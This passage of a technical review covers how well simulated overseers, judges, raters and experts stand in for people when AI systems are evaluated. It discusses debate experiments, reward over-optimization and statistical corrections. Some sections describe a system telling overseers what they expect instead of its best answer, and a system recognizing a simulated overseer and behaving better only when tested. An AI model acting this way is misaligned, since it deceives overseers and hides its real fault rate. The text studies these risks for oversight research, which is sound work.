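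Longer training could make this worse. When the gap in ability was large, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. This is simulator overfitting, in which the student overfits to the weak labels as it would to a simulated partner. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 more points of the gap on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

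Later theory supports this part of the study. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the weak teacher and the training objective set the main limits, and that the student should not train on weak labels for too long. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree, so a student that copies its teacher perfectly has no guaranteed advantage.

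Burns and colleagues describe two main differences from the real case, and both may make their results too optimistic. The first is that human errors may be easier for a model to learn than another model's errors, since language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In the experiments, larger students copied the supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did, perhaps because those errors were hard to learn. A future system might predict exactly what its human overseers would say, errors included, and give them that instead of its best answer. Using a small model as the overseer would make this failure look rarer than it is.

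The second difference is that the students' training data probably included text about many of the tasks, written by people who could do them, so the weak labels only had to bring out what the students had already learned. A system with abilities beyond any person's would have no such text to learn from. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier to supervise a newer model that had learned from pictures without any labels, and the student again did much better than its teacher. As another check, they suggest having children of about eight or nine supervise today's strongest models.

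### Debates before model judges and human judges

An overseer can also ask the stronger system for help. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Proponents hope that a false argument is easier to recognize when an equally able opponent attacks it.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with both simulated and human judges. Each question had two possible answers and was about a science-fiction story of roughly 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which the debaters could read and the judge could not. The debaters argued for three rounds, and a tool marked whether their quotations came from the story. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge can question a single model that argues for an answer that is wrong half the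 time.

| Help for the judge | Model judge correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Debate ranked first, consultancy second and no help last with both the model judge and human judges. The benefit of debate over no help was 28 points with both. But the results with the model judge greatly understated the benefit of consultancy, which was 6 points with the model and 18 with people. As a result, debate led consultancy by 22 points with the model judge and by only 10 with people.

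Whether this counts as a failure of the simulation depends on the measure. Debate removed 48% of the errors that the model judge made in consultancy and 45% of those that people made, so a developer who used the model judge to predict the share of errors removed would have been nearly right. If the developer had used it to predict the difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy, they would have expected twice the real benefit.

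The human judges were not typical members of the public. Thirty people went through training, and the researchers kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions best. Those 21 then had weeks of practice. Less careful overseers might do worse, and the model judge's scores may be closer to theirs.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would prefer. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The debate result also held with two other judge models whose preferences had not influenced the choice of arguments. This is a useful test of whether the result depends on which model simulates the judge. However, the main result with human judges covers only the most persuasive debaters, so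 the evidence that accuracy rises with debaters' persuasiveness comes mostly from simulated judges.

The researchers acknowledge that their judges were weaker only because they could not read the story. A more capable system may reason in ways the judge cannot follow, in which case verified quotations may not help. They also leave open whether debate would work with deceptive models, because the models they tested had training that encourages honesty.

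### Debate without a hidden text

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, most of which gave the judge the same information as the debaters. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro for the debaters and four models, but no humans, as judges.

Debate beat consultancy on all types of task, in line with the earlier study. But where there was no text to hide, the comparison between debate and letting the judge answer alone depended on the judge:

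| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

A researcher who used only one of these simulated judges could have concluded that debate helps, harms or makes no difference, depending on which one. Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate had a small benefit or none. A p-value of 0.037 for one of several judges is weak support even for a small benefit.

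Human judges might benefit more from debate than AI judges do. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the usual training prepares language models to answer questions directly but not to judge debates. If so, their experiment partly measures how unfamiliar the judges were with the format. Asking the models to reason step by step before deciding did not help, and often made them less accurate. The study of science-fiction stories shows that human judges also need practice, but they may not have the same difficulty.

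In a second experiment, the consultant could choose which answer to defend, as a real assistant would. It chose correctly on 84% of the questions with no hidden text. The judges tended to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. When the stronger model could choose its answer in a debate, where an opponent could attack it, judges were much better at noticing when the model was wrong, though somewhat less accurate when it was right.

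Overall accuracy can hide this difference. If the consultant answers 84 of 100 questions correctly, a judge who always agrees with it is right 84 times but catches none of its 16 errors. A judge who accepts 90% of the right answers and catches half the wrong ones is right 83.6 times on average. The two judges are almost equally accurate, but only the second is useful as an overseer.

The closest human evidence comes from a study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it. In Khan and colleagues' study, people gained 18 points from consultancy. The tasks and models were different, but together these results suggest that simulated judges may be worse than people at using a single unreliable adviser. People don't always benefit from a model's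 help, however. In a study by Bean and colleagues, people who consulted a model about medical problems chose no better than those without one.

### Simulated raters

Most chatbots learn from human raters, who see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the raters with language models and tested whether this led to the same conclusions about training methods.

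In one study, researchers made 13 simulated raters by giving OpenAI's models different instructions and examples. Without added noise, these raters agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. The simulated raters cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with $300 for people.

For training, Dubois and colleagues also reversed a random 25% of the simulated choices. The reversals lower agreement with people from 65% to about 57.5% (0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 35%), but they favour neither answer. If the simulated raters prefer one answer 80% of the time before the reversals, they still prefer it 65% of the time afterwards.

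The researchers then trained models on simulated choices and had simulated raters compare them with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Separately, they trained models by the same methods on human choices and had people make the same comparison. Models that did not learn from feedback were the same in both tests. A score of 50% means the raters judged a model to be as good as Davinci003.

| Model or training method | Simulated raters | People |
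|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning against the reward model) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Choosing the best of 1,024 answers by reward | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (imitating the best answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitating 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Imitating 10,000 examples (the starting point for feedback) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME (imitating the preferred answers) | 36.6% | 37.9% |
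| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, before any of this training | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. Only two neighbouring pairs changed places. Some of this agreement was predictable without a simulation, since GPT-4 would obviously beat an untrained LLaMA. Among the six models the researchers trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94, with one swapped pair. This is still good evidence that simulated raters can identify the better *training method*, at least for a small model and simple requests.

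They were much worse at showing whether a particular model had improved. In simulation, PPO raised its starting model's score from 36.7% to 46.8%. But when people compared the simulation-trained PPO model with Davinci003, they preferred it only 43% of the time, slightly less often than they preferred its starting model. PPO trained on human feedback reached 55%. The simulation therefore correctly ranked PPO as the best of the training methods, but the model it produced was no better than the starting model by human judgment.

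Dubois and colleagues also trained a model with PPO on the choices of a single GPT-4 rater without the added noise. People preferred this model 50% of the time, so training on the more consistent rater's choices produced the better model. However, the single rater was a worse stand-in for people. With human raters, models improved up to a point and then declined as their reward model scores kept rising. The varied, noisy raters reproduced this decline but the single GPT-4 rater did not, so a researcher who relied on it would have concluded that training could safely continue much longer.

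This happened even though the single rater agreed with people at least as often as the others did. It was too consistent, scoring only 0.10 on a measure of how much choices varied, compared with 0.35 for people and 0.43 for the noisy raters. Agreement with people on individual choices is therefore not enough to show that a simulated rater will reproduce the course of training.

*AlpacaFarm* also assumes that the simulated rater is much more capable than the model it judges, whereas scalable oversight concerns overseers who are less capable than the model they judge. The paper therefore supports using a strong model in place of ordinary raters, but not using a weak model in place of people who oversee a more capable one.

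### Too much training against a judge

The decline that Dubois and colleagues observed is called over-optimization. A reward model predicts its raters' judgments imperfectly, so a chatbot trained against it for too long produces answers that score higher with the reward model but that the raters like less. Measuring this precisely would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human raters in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

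The researchers treated the verdicts of a reward model with six billion parameters as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, the "proxies", learned from the labels. The researchers then optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded the score the gold model would have given. They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method, "best of n", in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one.

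The gold score first rose and then fell. For best of n, it followed the formula

R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the measure used for the Hanabi proxies) between the answers the proxy picks and the model's usual ones. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β how soon it turns down. The divergence itself is log n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the scores would be:

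| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers would be no better than choosing from six, although the proxy's score would be far higher. The highest possible gold score is α²/(4β), so halving β would double it. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more labels also reduced the damage. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

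For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d in place of the second d. The pattern is the same, but the model moves further from its starting point before the score peaks.

Gao and colleagues think the fall occurs because optimization leads to answers unlike any the proxy learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers. Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. They inflate the winner's score, as in the earlier example of the 100 policies, but the winner's real quality still rises with the number of candidates.

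*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later researchers found the same rise and fall when they trained models directly on preferences, without a reward model. It also points out that the original work varied the number of labels but did not derive a law for their effect.

Using a model as the human also means the experiment can't test what happens when people prefer an answer that only looks good, because the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. If a language model fooled the gold model with a similar trick, the experiment would record an improvement. The real damage from over-optimization may therefore be greater than the gold score indicates.

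The gold model is also perfectly consistent, since it always picks the answer it scores higher. Over-optimization appeared anyway, so it does not require inconsistent raters, although they mattered in *AlpacaFarm*. A proxy that is too small or has too little data can be enough to cause it. The experiment cannot show how much worse the problem would become with a judge who also got tired or changed their mind.

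### Faults that both models miss

Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not carry over to people because reward models resemble one another. Their gold model and proxies all had the same GPT-3 design. Any simulated overseer can have this problem, since one that learned from much the same data as the system it judges may miss the errors that system makes.

Suppose a system gives a faulty answer in 10% of cases. Half of the faults come from a gap in its training that the judge shares, and the judge misses 80% of these. It misses only 10% of the others. The share of all answers that are faulty and pass the judge is then

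0.05 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 4.5%

A researcher who had tested the judge on errors from an unrelated system might have measured a 10% miss rate and predicted that only 1% of answers would contain undetected faults. A human overseer would also miss some faults, but not necessarily the same ones as the judge.

Some evidence suggests that judges favour models like themselves. Kenton and colleagues found that judges from the Gemini family rated GPT-3.5's debating lower than its general ability would suggest, and they suspect that the judges prefer models from their own family. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated raters preferred answers from the model they were built on. Neither result measures how often similar models miss the same errors, which is a separate problem from liking a familiar style.

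The experiments with weak labels come closer, but they concern errors that one model picked up by training on another's labels. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. This may mean that models share fewer errors when they differ greatly in size, and that the risk is greatest when the judge is about as capable as the system it judges and has had similar training. This inference is tentative, because a shared gap in the training data could affect models of any size.

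Debate helps only if one of the debaters can identify the fault. The debaters are usually copies of the same model, so if the model has a false belief, the copy defending the truth may argue badly. Khan and colleagues read the debates that people had judged wrongly and found that the most common cause of error was a weak argument for the correct answer. The argument was usually weak because the debater chose poor quotations, not because it had a false belief, but a better judge would have had the same weak argument to work with.

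Averaging the ratings of a panel of AI judges does not remove the errors they share. The 13 simulated raters in *AlpacaFarm* had different instructions, but they all came from one company's models. Judges from several developers would probably share fewer errors, though developers train on much of the same public text.

### When the system recognizes the overseer

So far, the system under test has behaved the same way regardless of who was judging it. A capable model may instead work out that its overseer is a program and act differently. Simulated customers wrote more politely than people and volunteered information in complete sentences, and a simulated overseer may have similar habits that reveal it is a program.

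Let q be the probability that the system recognizes the simulated overseer. If its fault rate is f₁ when it does and f₀ when it takes the overseer for a real one, the test will measure

q · f₁ + (1 − q) · f₀

Suppose the system behaves better when it recognizes a test, so that f₁ is 1% and f₀ is 10%. If it recognizes the stand-in 80% of the time, the measured rate is 2.8%, less than a third of the rate with real overseers. Running the test more often will make the estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 10%. The test can also overstate the rate, if a system takes less care when it believes that nothing real is at stake.

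How much this matters depends on how the overseer takes part. In what Khan and colleagues call static debate, the judge reads the arguments only after the debate has ended. The debaters cannot react to the judge, so people and models cannot have reached different verdicts because the debaters recognized who was judging. In consultancy, the judge's questions could reveal whether the judge is a person. An overseer who talks to the system throughout a long task gives it many more chances to find out.

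The debaters' instructions also explained the game, so they did not have to infer that the situation was artificial. That is acceptable in a study of how well judges recognize good arguments, but it would be a serious weakness in a study of whether a system behaves well when it believes its actions have real consequences. Gao and colleagues likewise thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge on purpose, and cautioned against extending their formulas to systems that could.

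More capable systems make the question harder to avoid, especially in automated audits, where one model plays the user or overseer, another is under test and a third may rate how realistic the conversation was. The danger can be expressed with the total variation distance from the bound on the simulation gap. If an ideal observer saw equal numbers of real and simulated conversations and had to tell them apart, its best possible accuracy would be

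accuracy = ½ + ½ · distance

At a distance of 0.5, the ideal observer would be right 75% of the time, but a model that rates realism is not an ideal observer. If it can tell the simulated conversations from the real ones, the simulation has a flaw that the system under test might also detect. The system may also detect a difference that the rater misses, particularly if it is more capable than the rater. A high realism rating from a weaker model therefore gives only limited assurance that a stronger one will mistake the simulated overseer for a real one.

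## Which checks show how far a simulated expert can be trusted?

A developer can test a simulated expert before relying on it. The table lists four checks, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What it requires | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the expert's accuracy, delay, availability and cost | More simulated runs | Conclusions that depend on one assumed value | Behaviour that none of the settings describes |
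| Test with simulated experts withheld from training | Several different simulated experts | Adaptation to one expert's habits | Faults that all the simulated experts share |
| Compare simulated and human behaviour | Recordings of real experts | Unrealistic behaviour in the states the policy reaches | The effect of that behaviour on the score |
| Run a small study with real experts | Experts' time | The real score, within a margin of error | Rare failures and small differences |

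Little of the evidence on these checks comes from simulated experts. Most of it comes from simulated users or from robotics, where researchers simulate rooms and objects. The same statistical methods apply in all these cases.

### Find where the ranking flips

The developer of a simulated expert has to choose its accuracy, response speed, availability and cost per request. They can vary these settings instead of defending one choice, and find the point at which the ranking of two policies reverses.

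Take the hard cases from the earlier example, where the novice is right 40% of the time, the simulated expert is right 90% of the time and a request costs 0.2. Suppose that the expert answers only a fraction q of the requests and the novice decides the rest. Every request also carries a penalty of 0.01 for each of the d seconds spent waiting. Asking then changes the average score on a hard case by

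q(e − n) − c − 0.01 · d

If the simulated expert always answers immediately, asking adds 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The table shows how much each setting can change, with the others fixed, before asking stops being worthwhile.

| Setting | Simulated value | Threshold | One third of the way there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on hard cases | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Delay | 0 seconds | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |
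| Availability | 100% | 40% | 80% |
| Cost of a request | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If all four settings move a third of the way to their thresholds, asking changes the score by 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.08, and never asking becomes the better policy, even though each setting on its own seems far from its threshold. Developers should therefore test combinations of settings. Five values for each of the four settings give 625 combinations, and developers can test a random selection if the simulation is slow.

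The range of values tested also matters. Bignold and colleagues changed accuracy and availability together in their optimistic, realistic and pessimistic advisers, so their direct evidence can't show which mattered more. Among the advisers that judged the agent's last action as good or bad, halving the human figures made the pessimistic one right only 24% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An agent would do well by doing the opposite of what this adviser recommended, so the adviser is a poor model of an unskilled person. A better range would run from the worst to the best individual expert in a small set of recordings. Measured delays are also better than guesses. *Interactive Visual Gym* tested its assistants with both a fixed delay of two time steps and measured delays.

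A developer can keep the policy fixed during the sweep or retrain it for each combination. Keeping it fixed shows what happens if real experts turn out to be slower than expected. Retraining shows whether one method still beats another when both are trained for slow experts, but it takes much more compute.

The sweep also helps identify what to measure with people. Delay alone is not a concern if the ranking flips at a delay of 30 seconds and operators always answer within five. But if the ranking flips at 80% accuracy on hard cases and nobody knows how accurate the operators are, their accuracy is the first thing to measure. The sweep cannot detect problems that its settings don't represent, such as an operator starting to ignore alerts after too many false ones.

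### Withhold some simulated experts

A policy can depend on its training partner's habits even if it copes with changes in accuracy and delay. To test for this, a developer can divide the simulated experts into three groups:

1. Build several simulated experts of different kinds, such as a script with delays, a trained network and a clone of recorded operators.
2. Before training starts, assign each one to training, selection or the final test.
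3. Train the policy with the first group, and use the second to choose between versions and decide when to stop.
4. Test the chosen policy once with the third group, and report the result for each expert.

The third group keeps the selection effect out of the final result, provided that the developer does not change the policy after seeing it.

The number of withheld experts limits the precision of the test. Suppose a policy's score varies from expert to expert with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average over four experts then has a standard error of 5 points, and running more episodes with each expert does not reduce it. The real uncertainty is larger, because four programs from one laboratory are not a random sample of the experts the policy will be used with. The lowest of the four scores is worth reporting as well as the average.

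A developer with only five simulated experts can train a policy with four, test it with the fifth, and repeat until each expert has been used for testing once. The five results evaluate the training method rather than the final policy, which would be trained with all five experts and have none left for testing.

Performance can drop much more with a withheld partner than it does with people, as it did for the restaurant guide. A good result with a withheld partner can still hide faults that all the partners share.

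### Compare behaviour in the states the policy reaches

Recordings of real experts can reveal some of these shared faults. When measuring a simulated expert's error on the recordings, a developer should weight each state by how often the policy asks for help there. The bound on the simulation gap implies that a low average error alone is not enough to trust the simulated expert.

Suppose that when a robot is stuck at a door, operators reverse 60% of the time and push forward 40% of the time, while the simulated expert reverses 90% of the time and pushes forward 10% of the time. The total variation distance between them in this state is 0.3. If they behave identically everywhere else and this state makes up 2% of the recordings, the average distance over the recordings is 0.006. But if 25% of a trained policy's requests to hand over control happen at the door, the average distance over its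 requests is 0.075, more than twelve times as large.

The developer should run the finished policy, collect the states in which it asks for help and look for similar states in the recordings. The share of states without a match is worth reporting, because the comparison with the recordings doesn't cover them. To fill these gaps, the developer could show operators the unmatched states in the simulation and let them take over for a few seconds, which would take less of their time than full sessions.

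Measures of realistic behaviour can miss serious faults. The evidence for this is indirect, because Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested simulated users rather than simulated experts. They introduced ten faults, such as changing the user's goal, removing requirements or telling the user to approve broken work, and ran the same sessions with and without each fault to see whether the scores fell. Sets of measures from three earlier studies detected six, five and six of the faults. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they proposed it in response to the gaps they had found, and a fault counted as detected if any single measure fell reliably. Faults chosen by someone else would test the set more fairly.

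One of the ten shows how two errors can cancel. The unaltered simulated user wrote more messages than real users. When the researchers cut its conversations short, its scores for session length and mix of messages rose because both became more realistic, even though it now stopped too early to check the agent's work properly. In another case, a real user set up a video channel about alternate history, but the simulated user chose internet mysteries and requested a logo and banner to match. It still got full marks for keeping to its goal on two of the earlier measures, presumably because it was still setting up a channel.

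The measures also worked much better on averages than on single conversations. Even with the best measure, a threshold that let through only 5% of the faulty conversations, pooled across five of the faults, let through only 10% of the unaltered ones. A developer can therefore use such scores to compare two simulated users over many sessions, but not to filter out individual bad conversations.

A comparison with people can also show that a simulated person has knowledge real people would lack. One of the simulated users put code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real users did. In one session, a real user complained that a program was "just like not updating", while the simulated user identified the programming mistake and said how to fix it. A simulated operator with access to the simulator's full map would have a similar advantage over a real operator with only a camera image.

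*Interactive Visual Gym* found that its simulated users wrote messages about as long as people's but spoke to the assistant much more often. The paper suggests that the software may have given them too many prompts to consider speaking. A simulated overseer that has to decide at every step whether to intervene might intervene too often for the same reason.

A developer can look for the source of a difference between a simulated person and a real one by testing the simulated person's judgement separately from its other behaviour. Kirk and colleagues had a simulated user rank the assistants either after reading the real person's four conversations or after holding its own. A simulated overseer could likewise start by judging recordings that a human overseer has already judged. If the two overseers disagree on the same recordings, the fault is in the simulated overseer's judgement. If they disagree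 only when it runs its own sessions, the fault is probably in how it questions or corrects the system.

### Measure whether the ranking is right

A simulated expert can behave unlike a person and still rank policies correctly. To check the ranking, researchers need to test several policies both in simulation and in reality. Roboticists have made this comparison most often, so the evidence is indirect, but the same measures would work for simulated experts.

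In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a laboratory room so that nine navigation programs could face the same obstacles in simulation and on a real robot. Each program made 45 runs in each setting, and the real runs took 40.5 hours. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the programs' simulated and real scores, which is 1 if the plotted scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

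With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between success rates in simulation and on the real robot was only 0.18. Nearly all the programs almost always succeeded in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. A major cause was that the programs had overfitted to the simulator. The simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, and the programs had learned to use this as a shortcut, but the real robot stopped on contact. Turning off the sliding raised the correlation to 0.844.

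That figure is probably too high, because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings and reported the best one for the same nine programs. With only nine programs, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 0.4 to 0.97 by the usual approximation. More runs per program would not narrow it much, because the sample size is the number of programs. A developer would learn very little from a correlation over three or four help-seeking policies.

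Pearson correlation can be low even when the ranking is perfect, if the relationship is curved. Two other measures use only the order. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation between the ranks. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked nine agents, which form 36 pairs. The simulated user that agreed best with the reference ranking had a τ of 0.67, so it got 30 pairs right and 6 wrong. The simulated user with the best overall score had a τ of 0.44, with 26 right and 10 wrong. (The reference ranking came from a language model's labels of real users' reactions, and the same model labelled the simulated reactions. Any errors it made in both could have inflated the agreement.)

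These two measures treat every reversal alike, although swapping two nearly equal policies does little harm. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, therefore proposed the Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV). With R_i as the real score of policy i and N as the number of policies,

violation(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if the simulation puts i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0

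MMRV = (1/N) · Σ_i max_j violation(i, j)

For each policy, the measure takes the most serious reversal that involves it, then averages these over all policies. Zero is best. Suppose two simulations each get one pair wrong:

| Policy | Real score | First simulation | Second simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Spearman correlation | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
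| MMRV | | 0.013 | 0.133 |

Only the MMRV distinguishes the two simulations. A developer who used the first to look for the best policy would always find it, but one who used the second would choose a policy that is 20 points worse.

The same calculation, applied to the averages that Kadian and colleagues report for a score that also rewards short routes, gives an MMRV of about 0.11 with sliding and about 0.04 without it. Even with sliding, the simulation ranked the best program first, though by only one point.

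The MMRV can be low even when the ranking is wrong, because it cannot exceed the spread of the real scores. If all the policies score within three percentage points of one another, even a completely reversed ranking gives at most 0.03. Evaluators should therefore report the real scores alongside it.

A simulator that matches reality well for one set of policies may not do so for another. Li and colleagues reported that results from their simulator, SIMPLER, correlated strongly with real results. But *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using five robot policies and found that SIMPLER matched reality least well. Its average Spearman correlation was 0.40 and its MMRV 0.128, compared with 0.70 and 0.030 for the best simulator, REALM. However, the two studies used different tasks, and five policies are so few that,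 in a single comparison, a random ranking would reach a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

Agreement also depended on the conditions. VLA-Arena, the third simulator, ranked the five policies in the same order as the real tests when the researchers reworded the robot's instructions, but its ranking had a Spearman correlation of zero with the real one when they changed the lighting or blurred the image. The paper recommends checking whether the same changes do the most harm in simulation and in reality. In the real tests, unfamiliar objects harmed the policies most, followed by a new arrangement of objects. REALM reproduced this order, but VLA-Arena reversed it. For a simulated expert, the equivalent would be to check whether slow answers harm a policy more than wrong ones with both the simulated expert and a real one.

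Other studies found that agreement with real results varies widely. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between a general benchmark and results on real robots, but 0.895 for a simulation built to match the real tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with 752 real tests of picking up objects, and positive but less certain correlations for opening and closing things. A developer should therefore measure agreement for the task at hand instead of relying on a simulator's general reputation.

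### Correct the simulation with a few human trials

None of these measures gives the score that a policy will reach with real experts. For that, some real experts have to take part, and even a few trials can be very informative. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), an AI agent wrote a program for a robot to plug in a charger. After ten rounds of practice in simulation, the program failed in all 30 real trials because it could not even grasp the plug. The simulated images were too clean, and the simulated depth camera lacked the real one's close-range blind spots. A single real trial would have revealed the problem. An agent that practised on the real robot wrote a program that succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, and one that could use both the robot and a simulator wrote a program that succeeded in all 30. (The researchers developed only one program under each condition.)

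When the simulation is less badly wrong, a small human study can correct a large simulated one. Let f be the policy's result on a task with the simulated expert, and y its result on the same task with a real one. The average real result is

E[y] = E[f] + E[y − f]

The developer can estimate the first term from many cheap simulated runs and the second from a few tasks done with both experts:

estimate = (mean of f over N simulated tasks) + (mean of y − f over n shared tasks)

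If the simulated expert makes every result ten points too high, the first term rises by ten points and the second falls by ten. The estimate is therefore right on average however poor the simulation is. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023 to combine a few real measurements with many machine-learning predictions.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 72% of 2,000 simulated tasks. On 100 other tasks, drawn at random from the same pool, it succeeds 70% of the time with the simulated expert and 60% with people. The corrected estimate is

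0.72 + (0.60 − 0.70) = 0.62

Its precision depends on how well the simulation predicts the result of each task. If ρ is the correlation between f and y across tasks, then

(standard error)² = Var(y − f)/n + Var(f)/N

Var(y − f) = Var(y) + Var(f) − 2ρ · SD(y) · SD(f)

Each trial either succeeds or fails, so the variances are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for people and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the simulation. If the correlation ρ is 0.6, the variance of the difference is about 0.18 and the standard error is about 0.044, compared with 0.049 for the 100 human trials alone. If ρ is 0.2, the variance of the difference rises to 0.36 and the standard error to about 0.061, so the developer would have got a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulation. In this example, the correction helps only if ρ is above about 0.49.

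At a correlation of 0.6, the two experts lead to the same result on about 81 of the 100 shared tasks. At 0.2, they do so on about 63. The results would match on 54 tasks even if they were unrelated.

### Give a poor simulation less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, prevent a poor simulation from doing harm by adding a weight λ:

estimate = (mean of y over the shared tasks) + λ · (mean of f over the simulated tasks − mean of f over the shared tasks)

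With λ = 1 this is the previous formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulation. It is right on average for any fixed λ, so the developer can choose the value that gives the smallest standard error. As *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) notes, the best weight is closely related to the correlation between real and predicted results. Minimizing the variance for an average gives

λ = ρ · SD(y) / (SD(f) · (1 + n/N))

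In the example, λ is about 0.61 when the correlation is 0.6. The estimate becomes 0.60 + 0.61 × (0.72 − 0.70), or about 0.612, and its standard error falls to 0.040. When the correlation is 0.2, λ is about 0.20 and the standard error is 0.048, slightly lower than with people alone.

With the best weight and unlimited simulated runs, n human trials are worth n/(1 − ρ²) trials without a simulation:

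| Correlation per task | Most that 100 human trials can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.4 | 119 |
| 0.6 | 156 |
| 0.8 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

With 2,000 simulated runs and a correlation of 0.6, the 100 trials give about as much precision as 152 trials would without simulation, and a million more simulated runs would add almost nothing. To get more precision, a developer needs either more people or a simulated expert that better predicts which tasks will succeed.

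Averaging several runs of the simulated expert on each shared task is an easy way to raise the correlation, because it removes some of the luck in single runs. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, where they applied the correction to robots that pick up objects. For each real starting position, they averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions. They used 60 shared tests and up to about 2,100 additional simulated ones.

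| Test | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| First policy, many objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Second policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Second policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

At a correlation of 0.72, the best weight could in theory save up to about half the trials. Badithela and colleagues saved less, partly because they did not use this weighting and partly because their confidence intervals are valid for any sample size, which makes them wider. The intervals in *PPI++* are exact only for large samples, and 20 or 30 human trials would be too few to estimate the correlation reliably.

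The last two rows show how fragile the correlation can be. They use the same policy and simulator, and differ only in whether the hardest starting position is included. The simulation predicted that this position was harder than the others, but not the smaller differences among the remaining three. Similarly, a simulated expert might predict that a novice needs more help on hard cases than on easy ones, yet be useless for predicting which hard cases the expert will solve.

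Researchers have begun to use the method with simulated people too. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) combines answers from real participants with answers from language models that play different kinds of people. It extends the correction to cases where the relationship between simulated and real answers is curved, so a simple weight is not enough. The paper reports improvements over earlier methods on four real datasets. This is also only indirect evidence about simulated experts, because the simulated people gave answers in experiments and did not take control from an agent.

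### When the correction fails

The shared tasks must be a random sample of the tasks that matter. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a simulation gap of 2 points, and half are hard, with a gap of 20. The average gap is 11 points. If a developer gives the operators only easy tasks to spare them effort, the correction removes 2 points and the estimate remains 9 points too high. The developer can deliberately choose more hard tasks if it calculates a separate correction for each kind and weights the corrections by each kind's true share of the tasks.

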